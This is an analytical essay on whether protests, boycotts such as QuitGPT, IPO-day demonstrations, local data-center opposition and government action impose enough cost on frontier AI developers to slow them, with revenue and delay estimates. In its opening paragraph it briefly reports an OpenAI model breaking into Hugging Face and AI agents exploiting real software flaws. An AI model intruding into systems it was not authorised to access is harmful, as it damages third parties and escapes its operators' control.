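There is little direct evidence that outside protest persuaded any of these people. The signers who explained why they signed mostly described what they had seen at work. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of testing AI capabilities. Dawn Song of Meta pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. About a week before the letter, news came out that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. That news probably influenced the signers more than the San Francisco march of July 11 did.

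Some of the letter's signers distanced themselves from the protesters. Mowshowitz notes that the word "pacing" set the letter apart from earlier calls for a pause or a shutdown. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that he did not favor stopping and would fight to prevent a permanent pause. Some opponents tried to discredit the letter by associating it with the movement against data centers.

AI company leaders and employees have clearly given the protests credibility, whether or not the protests have influenced them. Kaufmyn justified her blockade by quoting Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", and she told reporters that the companies' own leaders and experts knew the dangers. Protesters can cite Hubinger and Coxon for the same purpose.

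Protest could still affect staff in ways that wouldn't appear in a letter. A researcher who already has doubts may find them harder to ignore with a crowd outside, or may speak more readily once pausing AI no longer sounds eccentric. A student who sees a march may choose a different career and never apply to Anthropic, and there would be no record of that decision. These effects are plausible, but it is also plausible that employees who feel under attack would become more loyal to each other and to the company.

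### How pay and shares work against quitting

Anthropic's staff costs average about $322,000 per person per quarter. Shares made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion quarterly total, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). This comes to about $830,000 a year in shares for the average employee. Technology companies usually hand over such shares gradually, so employees who resign give up any they haven't yet received. Their loss could be much larger than the accounting figure if the shares have risen in value since the company granted them.

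Even an employee who believes there is a 10 percent chance of human extinction may stay, because one resignation barely changes that chance, while the employee who resigns loses all of the money. Many also believe they can do more good by staying. Coxon described this reasoning at Anthropic, where people think no rival will be as responsible as they are. The belief may be sincere, but it also serves the financial interest of someone with $830,000 a year at stake.

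The founders have far more at stake. Seven of them share about $200 billion almost evenly, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026), so a 4 percent fall in the company's value would cost each more than $1 billion. Amodei has pledged to give away 80 percent of his wealth, so charities would bear most of his loss. But the company describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, according to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026).

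Employees may have less financial reason to stay after their company goes public. Once they can sell their shares, they no longer depend on the company's continued success to become rich, and some will soon have enough money never to work again. A few who are worried about AI safety may decide to leave, or at least to speak more freely. It is too early to tell whether this will happen at Anthropic, which went public recently.

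Anthropic is also giving employees a small formal voice in how it is run by issuing them a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. By Mowshowitz's reading, employees and founders voting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. Because employees would be voting alongside the founders, this gives them little power to force a slowdown that the founders oppose.

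## Protest pressure on customers and investors

The QuitGPT boycott of 2026 may have cost OpenAI about $48 million a year in subscriptions, which is what the company takes in every 11 hours. Anthropic, another frontier developer, benefited most. Protesters have had less visible effect on investors. When Anthropic went public in November, police arrested protesters outside its headquarters and at the Nasdaq building in New York, and the company's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price.

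### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT boycott began in January 2026 over a political donation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's main fundraising group, according to Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The boycott grew much faster at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks just after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

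The organizers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the nonprofit Psst.org. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and they want the company to prohibit the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They call QuitGPT "not an anti-AI movement", and none of their demands would slow the development of AI. The boycott therefore tests customer pressure on demands that would be much easier for OpenAI to meet than a pause.

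The size of the QuitGPT boycott is uncertain. The organizers claimed 1.5 million participants by March 2 (Euronews, 2026) and 2.5 million soon afterward, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Both totals include people who canceled a subscription and people who only shared a post about the boycott. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, however, reports that the campaign's website claimed 1.5 million paid cancellations. In a later interview, the organizers said that 4.5 million people had joined, but estimated that they had directly caused only a little over 200,000 cancellations.

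At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions are worth $48 million a year. The organizers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no public share price, so that figure must be based on an assumed ratio of value to revenue.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites independent data from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower showing that the number of Americans removing the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday, February 28, from the day before. The organizers cite an increase of almost 600 percent. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13 percent that day and 5 percent the next, but it was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Removing the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and most of the people who left had never paid.

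Uninstalls stayed high for at least two months. Futurism reports that they were 413 percent above the previous year's level in March and 132 percent above it in April. ChatGPT had gained many users over that year, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. The campaign was still active in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as gaining attention. That same month, TechSpot published *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

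#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made some concessions within days. On March 2, it said in an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that new contract language would rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Altman admitted the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

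The change was limited. Mills reported on March 3 that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting explanations had raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) noted that Altman had announced no change on autonomous weapons. The donations didn't stop either. Attack of the Fanboy reported that Brockman and his wife had pledged another $25 million for 2026 to a fund that opposes candidates it considers hostile to AI.

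OpenAI could have fully met the demand about the Pentagon without much direct loss. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) puts the contract at $200 million, less than two days of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Still, that is about four times the yearly subscription revenue that the organizers think they cost the company. OpenAI changed the wording and kept the contract, which is roughly what Luders's theory would predict. It had also just seen the government turn against Anthropic for refusing.

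### Where the users went

Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reports that QuitGPT's organizers pointed people toward Claude, Google's Gemini and open-source models. The first two send customers to other frontier developers. The table shows each app's share of daily US users among the leading chatbot apps. Most of the figures come from monthly briefs by the data firm Apptopia, beginning with *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). ChatGPT's February figure comes from Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026).

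| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---:|---:|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | Nearly 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| July | — | 16.6% |
| August | — | 14.4% |

Angry users switching from ChatGPT could explain at most about a fifth of Claude's growth between February and March. The whole market grew by 5 percent over that period. For every 100 daily users the market had in February, ChatGPT went from 42 to about 41, while Claude went from 4 to more than 10.

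Many people added a second app. In May, 66 percent of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from 58 percent in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. But Apptopia later found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

ChatGPT was also losing share long before the Pentagon deal. According to Alberto, its share of daily US users fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) attributes OpenAI's failure to meet several monthly sales targets in early 2026 to Anthropic's progress in coding and business software.

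Claude's surge lasted about four months. Its daily users peaked in June and had fallen 12.4 percent by August, and its monthly downloads were 57 percent below their March high, according to Apptopia. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the quarter that included August.

The QuitGPT boycott moved a little money from OpenAI to Anthropic and cost the industry almost nothing. It may have helped the industry by giving Anthropic more revenue to spend on its next model. This result is consistent with QuitGPT's own goals, because rewarding a company that refused the Pentagon gives its rivals a reason to do the same. A boycott meant to slow AI development would require supporters to give up every frontier model, or to accept a worse one from a company that had slowed down. Such a boycott would be broad and difficult, whereas the historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, argues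 that boycotts work when they are narrow and easy.

### Which boycotts win concessions

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied more than a hundred boycotts of American companies that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Roughly a third of the companies conceded something. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already been declining. King thinks a boycott threatens a company mainly through its reputation, since few boycotts reduce sales very much.

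In March 2026, OpenAI fit King's description of a vulnerable company. The boycott received wide news coverage, ChatGPT was losing market share, and sales were below target. As expected of such a company, OpenAI quickly made a concession, even though the direct loss of subscriptions was trivial.

King's success rate is probably too high for boycotts in general, because most never reach a major newspaper. It also counts small concessions along with large ones. A company worried about its reputation has good reason to publish a safety policy or amend a contract, but the fact that a third of companies conceded something is very weak evidence of how likely one is to concede a three-month delay.

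### How many customers would have to leave

As in the formula for a three-month delay, let *g* be a developer's quarterly revenue growth and *s* the share of it that depends on new models. A year-long boycott costs as much as the delay when it removes a fraction

*f* = *sg* / (1 + *g*)

of revenue. The developer's size and profit margin cancel out, as long as a dollar of lost sales costs the same profit in both cases. At 45 percent growth, all of it dependent on new models, *f* is 0.45 / 1.45, or 31 percent.

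A shorter boycott has to be larger to have the same effect. The table uses the same growth assumptions as the earlier estimates for a delay at Anthropic, plus the assumption that every customer returns when the boycott ends.

| Growth per quarter | Share of growth that depends on new models | Customers who must leave for 3 months | For 6 months | For a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45% | All | Impossible | 96% | 31% |
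| 45% | Half | Impossible | 48% | 16% |
| 20% | All | 89% | 41% | 17% |
| 20% | Half | 45% | 20% | 8% |

"Impossible" means that the developer would lose less than the specified amount even if every customer left. The percentages weight customers by spending, so losing someone on a free plan counts as zero, or as a saving if the company was paying to serve them.

#### Consumers and businesses

At the time of the boycott, OpenAI had about 35 million individual subscribers, by Alberto's figures. At $20 a month, they would bring in $8.4 billion a year, or about two-fifths of the company's annualized revenue of $20 billion. A boycott by individuals alone would match a three-month delay only if 20 to 74 percent of them cancelled for a year. QuitGPT claims 200,000 cancellations, or 0.6 percent of individual subscribers. Alberto calls the loss a rounding error even in a much worse case, where 10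 million users leave, including 500,000 paying subscribers.

Anthropic depends even less on individual consumers. Businesses provided about four-fifths of its revenue, according to reports in 2025. If that is still true, at least 42 percent of its individual subscribers would have to leave for a year for the lost revenue to match the cost of a delay. On the highest estimate of that cost, losing all of them would not be enough.

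A campaign that persuaded a few very large business customers to leave could cost a developer more than one that persuaded millions of individuals. An AI consultant quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, which is 125 times what 200,000 ChatGPT subscribers pay in a month. The story is secondhand, and the client was obviously unusual.

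There is little sign of a campaign urging organizations to cancel their contracts with AI developers. QuitGPT's organizers describe one person at the University of Edinburgh who gathered 500 signatures against an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. Canceling it would cost OpenAI as much as losing about 4,200 individual subscribers, so such contracts are a sensible target for a small group. But companies that have built their software around a model have more to lose by leaving than someone deleting an app, and they already face pressure to consider price. The executives Axios interviewed worried that businesses would switch to cheaper models, and Axios reports no concerns about protest.

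### Protest and share prices

In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), King and Sarah Soule studied how investors reacted to 342 protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. Over a few days around each protest, they measured the abnormal return, which is the change in the company's share price beyond that expected from the movement of the whole market. The protests were associated with a fall of roughly 0.4 to 1 percent.

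The fall was larger when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when the press covered it more heavily. It was smaller when the company had already received a lot of coverage, presumably because investors had other information to judge it by. Few companies get more coverage than OpenAI and Anthropic, so the low end of the range seems the better guess for them. The protests reported in newspapers were also probably more alarming than the average protest, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect.

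Other research is mixed. Bartley and Child, in *Movements, Markets and Fields* (2011), studied anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s and found signs that they hurt the targets' share prices and, for some kinds of firm, sales. But Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999) that the long campaign for divestment from companies doing business in apartheid South Africa had little discernible effect on those companies' value. One explanation is that when some investors sell for moral reasons, others are willing to buy. The South Africa campaign was far larger than any directed at AI.

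#### Why a fall in value is not a loss of cash

A 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading would be $17.5 billion, more than the company's quarterly revenue. That loss is not comparable to the cost of a three-month delay, because it would fall on shareholders and leave the company's bank balance unchanged. Shareholders would lose money only on paper unless they sold, and those who kept their shares would have lost nothing if the price recovered the following week.

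The company does lose from a lower share price when it sells new shares or pays employees with them. If Anthropic wanted to raise $20 billion by selling new shares just after a 1 percent fall, it would need to issue about 1 percent more of them, which would cost the existing owners around $200 million. It also pays employees about $1.1 billion a quarter in shares, and giving them the same value at the lower price would take about $11 million more. Together, these costs are close to a hundredth of the headline figure.

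Any part of the fall that reflects lost future profits is real damage, but an estimate of lost sales already includes it.

OpenAI is more exposed to investor pressure than Anthropic because it still needs new funding to cover its losses. An investor who refuses to join OpenAI's next funding round has more effect than one who sells Anthropic shares to someone else. Still, OpenAI is valued at $1.25 trillion, so its investors don't seem to have been deterred.

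### The share sale of November 19

More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and police arrested about four of them, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and others worried about a financial bubble. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, was in the crowd.

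At least four protesters rushed to block the front door of Nasdaq's building in Times Square, New York, and were quickly arrested. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a crowd whose concerns were mostly not about AI safety. The group Stop Funding Billionaires argued that insiders would cash out while index funds left teachers' and firefighters' pensions exposed to a crash. One of those arrested objected to the military and immigration authorities using AI, but also demanded a freeze on "reckless AI development".

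Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price of $83, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Demand had been rising all week. Two days earlier, Anthropic had offered fewer shares, 825 million, at an expected $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

One day of trading can't show that investors ignored the protests, because the shares might have risen 18 percent without them. A study like King and Soule's compares a share's movement with its normal behavior, but a share has no trading history on its first day. Banks also tend to price new shares below what buyers will pay, so first-day rises are common with or without protests. And if investors already expected protests, the $83 price would have reflected that.

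Even for an established share, the effect of a single protest would be indistinguishable from the effects of other news. If a share typically moves 5 percent a day for unrelated reasons, it would take about 100 protests for a 1 percent effect to stand out clearly from chance. The $260 billion drop in Anthropic's value during its first afternoon of trading was about 15 times the size of that 1 percent effect.

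The pricing of its shares probably cost Anthropic more than the protesters did. The company sold the shares for about $13 billion less than they were worth at the close that day. It might have raised that difference in cash, although it probably couldn't have sold so many shares at the higher price.

### Why shareholders can't outvote the founders

Shareholders can also vote to change a company. In 2021 the small investment fund Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, yet won three seats on its board by persuading much larger shareholders that the company was handling climate change badly. AI protesters might hope to do something similar by winning over pension funds.

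Persuading shareholders to vote for a pause wouldn't work at Anthropic, because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote and could defeat the pause even if every other shareholder supported it. The founders' votes come from a single special share with no right to profits, so they keep their majority however few ordinary shares they own. They also control the election of the minority of directors that the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't choose.

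This makes Dario Amodei and his co-founders the only shareholders protesters really need to persuade. Their voting majority would also protect them if they chose to slow down. Other investors can sell, but an index fund has to hold whatever is in its index, so some of Anthropic's largest future owners may be unable to sell their shares or change the outcome of a vote.

### Public opposition and government retaliation in Anthropic's prospectus

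A company selling shares must tell buyers about the risks, and Anthropic used about 94 pages of its prospectus to do so. If the company saw protest as a serious threat to its business, it would probably say so there. In August, CNBC reported that the prospectus would name public antipathy toward AI and its data centers as a risk. Gizmodo noted that this would differ from SpaceX's prospectus, which covered a possible backlash by users or advertisers against offensive output from Grok but apparently not opposition to AI itself.

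Most of the political warnings that reporters cited from Anthropic's published IPO filing concern the government. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its public positions had attracted "criticism from influential political figures". Anthropic warned that it could face investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls among its disputes with the federal government.

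The longest-running of these disputes began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Nolan reports that the company warned the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases or demand extra contract protections.

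Public opposition and government retaliation can both lose Anthropic customers, but they push it in opposite directions. Public opposition adds to disruption cost because, like a boycott, it makes carrying on as before more expensive. Government retaliation punishes the company for being cautious, or for saying in public that others should be. It raises the concession cost, because a developer that gave protesters what they wanted could lose contracts and face investigations as well as fall behind its rivals. This helps explain OpenAI's half-measure in March, since a full refusal would have pleased QuitGPT but might have brought the same treatment Anthropic received.

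Risk factors are weak evidence of what managers fear. Lawyers write them to protect the company from lawsuits, so they list remote dangers alongside likely ones, including both human extinction and competition. Anthropic's actions are a better guide. It told investors that it had spoken out on AI policy and supported political groups and expected to continue doing both, even though it had already lost government business and the use of its two best models for 19 days.

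## Local opposition to data centers

At least $260 billion of planned American data centers were canceled in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). No boycott or blockade of a frontier developer has had a financial effect close to that size. But that figure greatly overstates the AI companies' losses, and the opponents mostly worried about issues such as electricity bills and water, not human extinction.

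Frontier developers need data centers to train new models and serve customers, and money or staff can't quickly replace them. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that only 1.4 percent of the space in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026. A new connection to the electricity grid takes seven to ten years in some cities, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A company that loses a site with power already arranged would therefore have trouble finding another.

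### How residents stop a project

Building a large data center often requires rezoning farmland or other open land, which a county board or town council must vote on, usually after a public hearing. Residents can fill the hearing, gather signatures and threaten to vote the members out. The climate company Relae counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of them and blocked four with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five.

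A project that wins its vote may still need permits for air pollution, water use or a gas pipeline, and the public can usually comment on each. Opponents can also sue. In 2025 a court threw out the rezoning for a very large campus in Prince William County, Virginia, because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing. Compass, one of the developers, has since withdrawn from the project.

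A moratorium stops all new data center projects while officials write rules. Some places now adopt one before anybody has proposed a project there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota.

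In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoria because they fell almost entirely on places where nobody was about to build. Maine, for example, had less than five megawatts planned, though its legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed. That argument soon weakened. On July 14, New York paused new projects above 50 megawatts while more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the pause can last up to a year. In September, the trade publication DCD reported that Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, had voted to pause new applications.

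Texas acted on a larger scale but more gently. On August 3 its governor halted approvals until the state had audited every data center seeking a grid connection (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The pause covered nearly 50 gigawatts of requests, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. But industry leaders praised the audit (Cobler 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*), and by November 18 state environmental regulators were reviewing permits again (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

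Seventeen ballot measures on data centers advanced during the 2026 election cycle. Data Center Watch found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections, but council members worried about reelection may respond to local opposition anyway.

### What the tallies count

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* report covers its record quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the lower figures for the second quarter. Fortune (2026) gives the 2025 total. Heatmap Pro, the data service of Heatmap News, counts only cancellations, and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives its 2025 count.

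| Tally | Period | Outcome counted | Projects | Announced value | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| Data Center Watch | Jan–Mar 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch | Apr–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | — | Gizmodo |
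| Heatmap Pro | Jan–Sept 2026 | Canceled | — | $260 billion | Heatmap News |
| Heatmap Pro | July–Sept 2026 | Canceled | — | $130 billion | Heatmap News |
| Relae | July–Sept 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

Heatmap Pro's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Relae's projects average $4 billion each, so a few very large proposals that only Heatmap Pro counted could explain the gap. Trackers also have to judge whether opposition caused a cancellation or only coincided with it. Heatmap News thinks its own total is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) puts Relae's total since 2024 at $271 million, evidently an error for $271 billion.

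None of these figures measures money lost. When a company drops a $4 billion proposal before construction, most of what it has spent has gone to land options, lawyers and engineers. Much of the $4 billion would have bought chips, which the company can put in another building. The $260 billion for canceled projects would have been spent over several years, so comparing it with the $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to invest this year is also misleading.

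Many proposed data centers would not have been built even without opposition. Announcing one costs little, and a company may apply in several places when it needs only one. In April, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of that to be phantom demand. They say nearly all the projects opponents have stopped had neither equipment on order nor a grid agreement. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and has an interest in criticizing cruder ones, but Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro have a commercial interest too, because they sell information about local opposition.

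About half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled, by Heatmap Pro's count. The rest went ahead or are still in dispute. No one seems to have counted how many of the canceled projects reappeared elsewhere, although Knuhtsen and colleagues say developers increasingly withdraw before a vote and then move to a friendlier county or file a new design.

### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

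Project Jupiter is a planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Oracle and the builder STACK Infrastructure are developing for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. The county backed it in September 2025, when the developers promised about $360 million over 30 years in place of property taxes. The campus would make its own electricity from gas, so it needed state air permits and a new pipeline.

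In March 2026, the state environment department postponed its air permit decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The department cited about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plan to change the application. In April, Oracle replaced the gas turbines with fuel cells, which would cut planned nitrogen oxide emissions from nearly 500 tons a year to about 37. But the fuel cells still needed the pipeline, which the State Land Office had refused to let cross state land. Environmental groups had also moved to join the federal case, and in May, federal regulators opened a full review.

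In June, Oracle still told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expected no power there until 2029. If SemiAnalysis is right, the project will be about two years late, and local opposition will explain only part of the delay. The developers had also chosen a power design very close to the limit for a simpler permit and relied on a pipeline that nobody had approved. The clearest effect of the public comments was the postponement of the permit decision, which added three months. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size but can add months to permits and hearings.

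### How much computing capacity arrives late

At the end of 2025 the United States had 241 gigawatts of data center projects in its pipeline, about a third of them in active development, according to figures from the research firm Wood Mackenzie in CIO Dive. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The average delay that opposition causes across that pipeline is

share of the pipeline affected × share that would have been built × months lost.

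Heatmap Pro counted 25 cancellations in 2025, totaling at least 4.7 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of the pipeline. For 2026, the capacity has to be estimated from the dollar value of the canceled projects, which is $260 billion. At $20 billion per gigawatt, that would be 13 gigawatts. The table assumes that a third of the capacity would have been built, that a canceled project takes a year to find another site, and that New York's pause lasts its full year.

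| Cause | Capacity affected | Share of pipeline | Months lost | Average delay across the pipeline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancellations, Jan–Sept 2026 | 13 GW | 5.4% | 12 | 7 days |
| Texas audit | 50 GW | 21% | 3.5 | 7 days |
| New York moratorium | 12 GW | 5% | 12 | 6 days |
| **Total** | **75 GW** | **31%** | — | **20 days** |

These numbers are very rough. Announced prices may or may not include chips, so a gigawatt could cost anywhere from $10 billion to $50 billion. The estimated delay from cancellations alone ranges from less than a day to two and a half months, depending on that cost, how many projects were real, and how long they take to move. The Texas row probably overstates the opponents' effect, since the grid operator had already planned to audit several proposals (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Some of New York's 12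 gigawatts isn't for data centers.

Power and construction problems probably cause longer delays than local opposition does. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy intelligence firm Currence that 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 will be late. If 40 percent is six months late, the average delay for the year's capacity is 2.4 months. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) gives almost identical figures from another firm, Sightline Climate, so the two estimates may well rest on the same data. Both firms include local opposition among the causes, but CIO Dive reports that the main cause is still power and electrical equipment. Chip shortages may matter as much. When chips ran short in the last quarter of 2025, additions to the pipeline fell by about 25 gigawatts from the previous quarter, nearly twice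 the estimated capacity of 2026's canceled projects.

SemiAnalysis disputes the claim that half of 2026's data center capacity is at risk. Over six months, it changed its forecast by only about 1 percent for the largest companies' own data centers and by less than 5 percent for rented space. If SemiAnalysis is right, developers have lost little computing capacity this year to local opposition or anything else. Most of the projects that residents are stopping now would have opened in 2028 or later.

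A delay that affects every developer resembles a coordinated slowdown. The earlier estimate was that a three-month coordinated slowdown would cost Anthropic $0.3 billion to $10 billion in profit, so a 20-day delay would cost it about $70 million to $2.2 billion. That is probably too high, because the company's existing computers would keep running. It is still far more than the $1.2 million estimated for a blockade of 2,000 staff, and it overlaps with the low estimates for Anthropic slowing down alone.

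A long delay at a single campus could cost its main user more. In 2025, a gigawatt of capacity supported roughly $10 billion a year of OpenAI's revenue. At that rate, if OpenAI were counting on a gigawatt at Project Jupiter from mid-2027 and received it 18 months late, about $15 billion in revenue would be at stake. If half of that were profit, the company would lose $7.5 billion with no replacement capacity, or $750 million if it found nine-tenths of the capacity elsewhere.

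### Why money or a new site usually settles it

These losses give developers a reason to win over local communities, which costs much less than slowing down. In Saline, Michigan, a local vote went against a $16 billion data center, also part of Stargate. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction began within weeks. The settlement included about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local projects, less than 0.1 percent of the data center's price. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant and leases it back to the city for $10 a year.

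Both *D* and *q* from the earlier inequality can be high here. Moving a data center 50 miles away is likely to end a protest by residents who object to its noise. But developers can settle such protests with a new site, a water plant or a cleaner generator. They don't have to slow their research, because the residents haven't asked for that.

Companies can also answer complaints about electricity bills by generating their own power. Projects that do so make up fewer than a tenth of announced facilities but nearly half of the capacity, according to Patrizio. Generating their own power can start a new dispute about air pollution, as it did in New Mexico.

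A developer short of computers might limit free users or raise prices before it slows the training of its next model. Scarcity could also help OpenAI and Anthropic stay ahead of smaller rivals, because the richest companies can pay in advance for equipment and hold land in several places.

Moving a project elsewhere works less well as more places refuse data centers. If New York, Texas and Loudoun County all kept strict limits for years, a company would have fewer good sites left, and each remaining county could ask for more in return for approval. Local opposition would then start to limit the whole industry's growth.

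### What AI safety protesters have to do with it

Very little of this opposition comes from people worried about extreme risks from AI. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* describes the motives as largely local, including higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. A resident quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that the cost of improving the power system "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility" rather than to the developer. Fortune also reports that about seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center nearby, far more than have heard of PauseAI.

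Little evidence suggests that PauseAI or Stop AI determined the outcome of any project, and neither appears in Data Center Watch's September briefing. Data centers were a bigger concern at Irreplaceable's October walkout and the "Dump Big Tech" protests in August. Even if safety protesters caused a tenth of the estimated delay, their share would be two days.

An alliance with local opponents of data centers would give AI safety protesters far more people. Data Center Watch counts 843 opposition groups in 49 states, and one petition against a project in Tennessee gathered more than 500,000 signatures. PauseAI can probably rely on a few hundred people worldwide. Local campaigners can also block projects without persuading AI executives, and a shortage of data centers holds back all the American developers at once.

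Allying with local opponents would make the safety groups' message less clear. If a town drops its objections in exchange for a water plant, a group that wants a pause gains nothing from the town's success. Safety campaigners might also repeat doubtful claims about water use, which would damage their credibility with the researchers they hope to persuade. Opponents of July's letter on pacing have already used the data center fight against it.

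A more serious problem is that a shortage of American sites could push new data centers abroad, including to countries unlikely to join the treaty that PauseAI wants. Inspectors enforcing that treaty would find it easier to check a few large sites in cooperative countries than many scattered ones. An alliance with local opponents makes more sense for safety groups if it seeks national limits on computing or a pause in training, instead of treating each canceled data center as a victory.

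## Protest as a route to government action

In June 2026 a government order took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. It may have cost the company about $240 million, more than any blockade or boycott has cost a frontier developer. Governments can also fine a company, ban its product or send its executives to prison. The strongest objection to comparing the cost of protest with a company's resources is therefore that protesters don't have to hurt a developer themselves if they can change what voters and legislators demand.

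A developer under a legal order can't weigh the cost of protest against the cost of giving in, so the earlier inequality no longer applies. If protest raised the chance of a one-year coordinated stop by one percentage point, the expected cost to Anthropic would be $8 million to $200 million on the earlier estimates, well above the $1.2 million cost of a blockade of 2,000 staff. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so obeying it should cost less than slowing down unilaterally.

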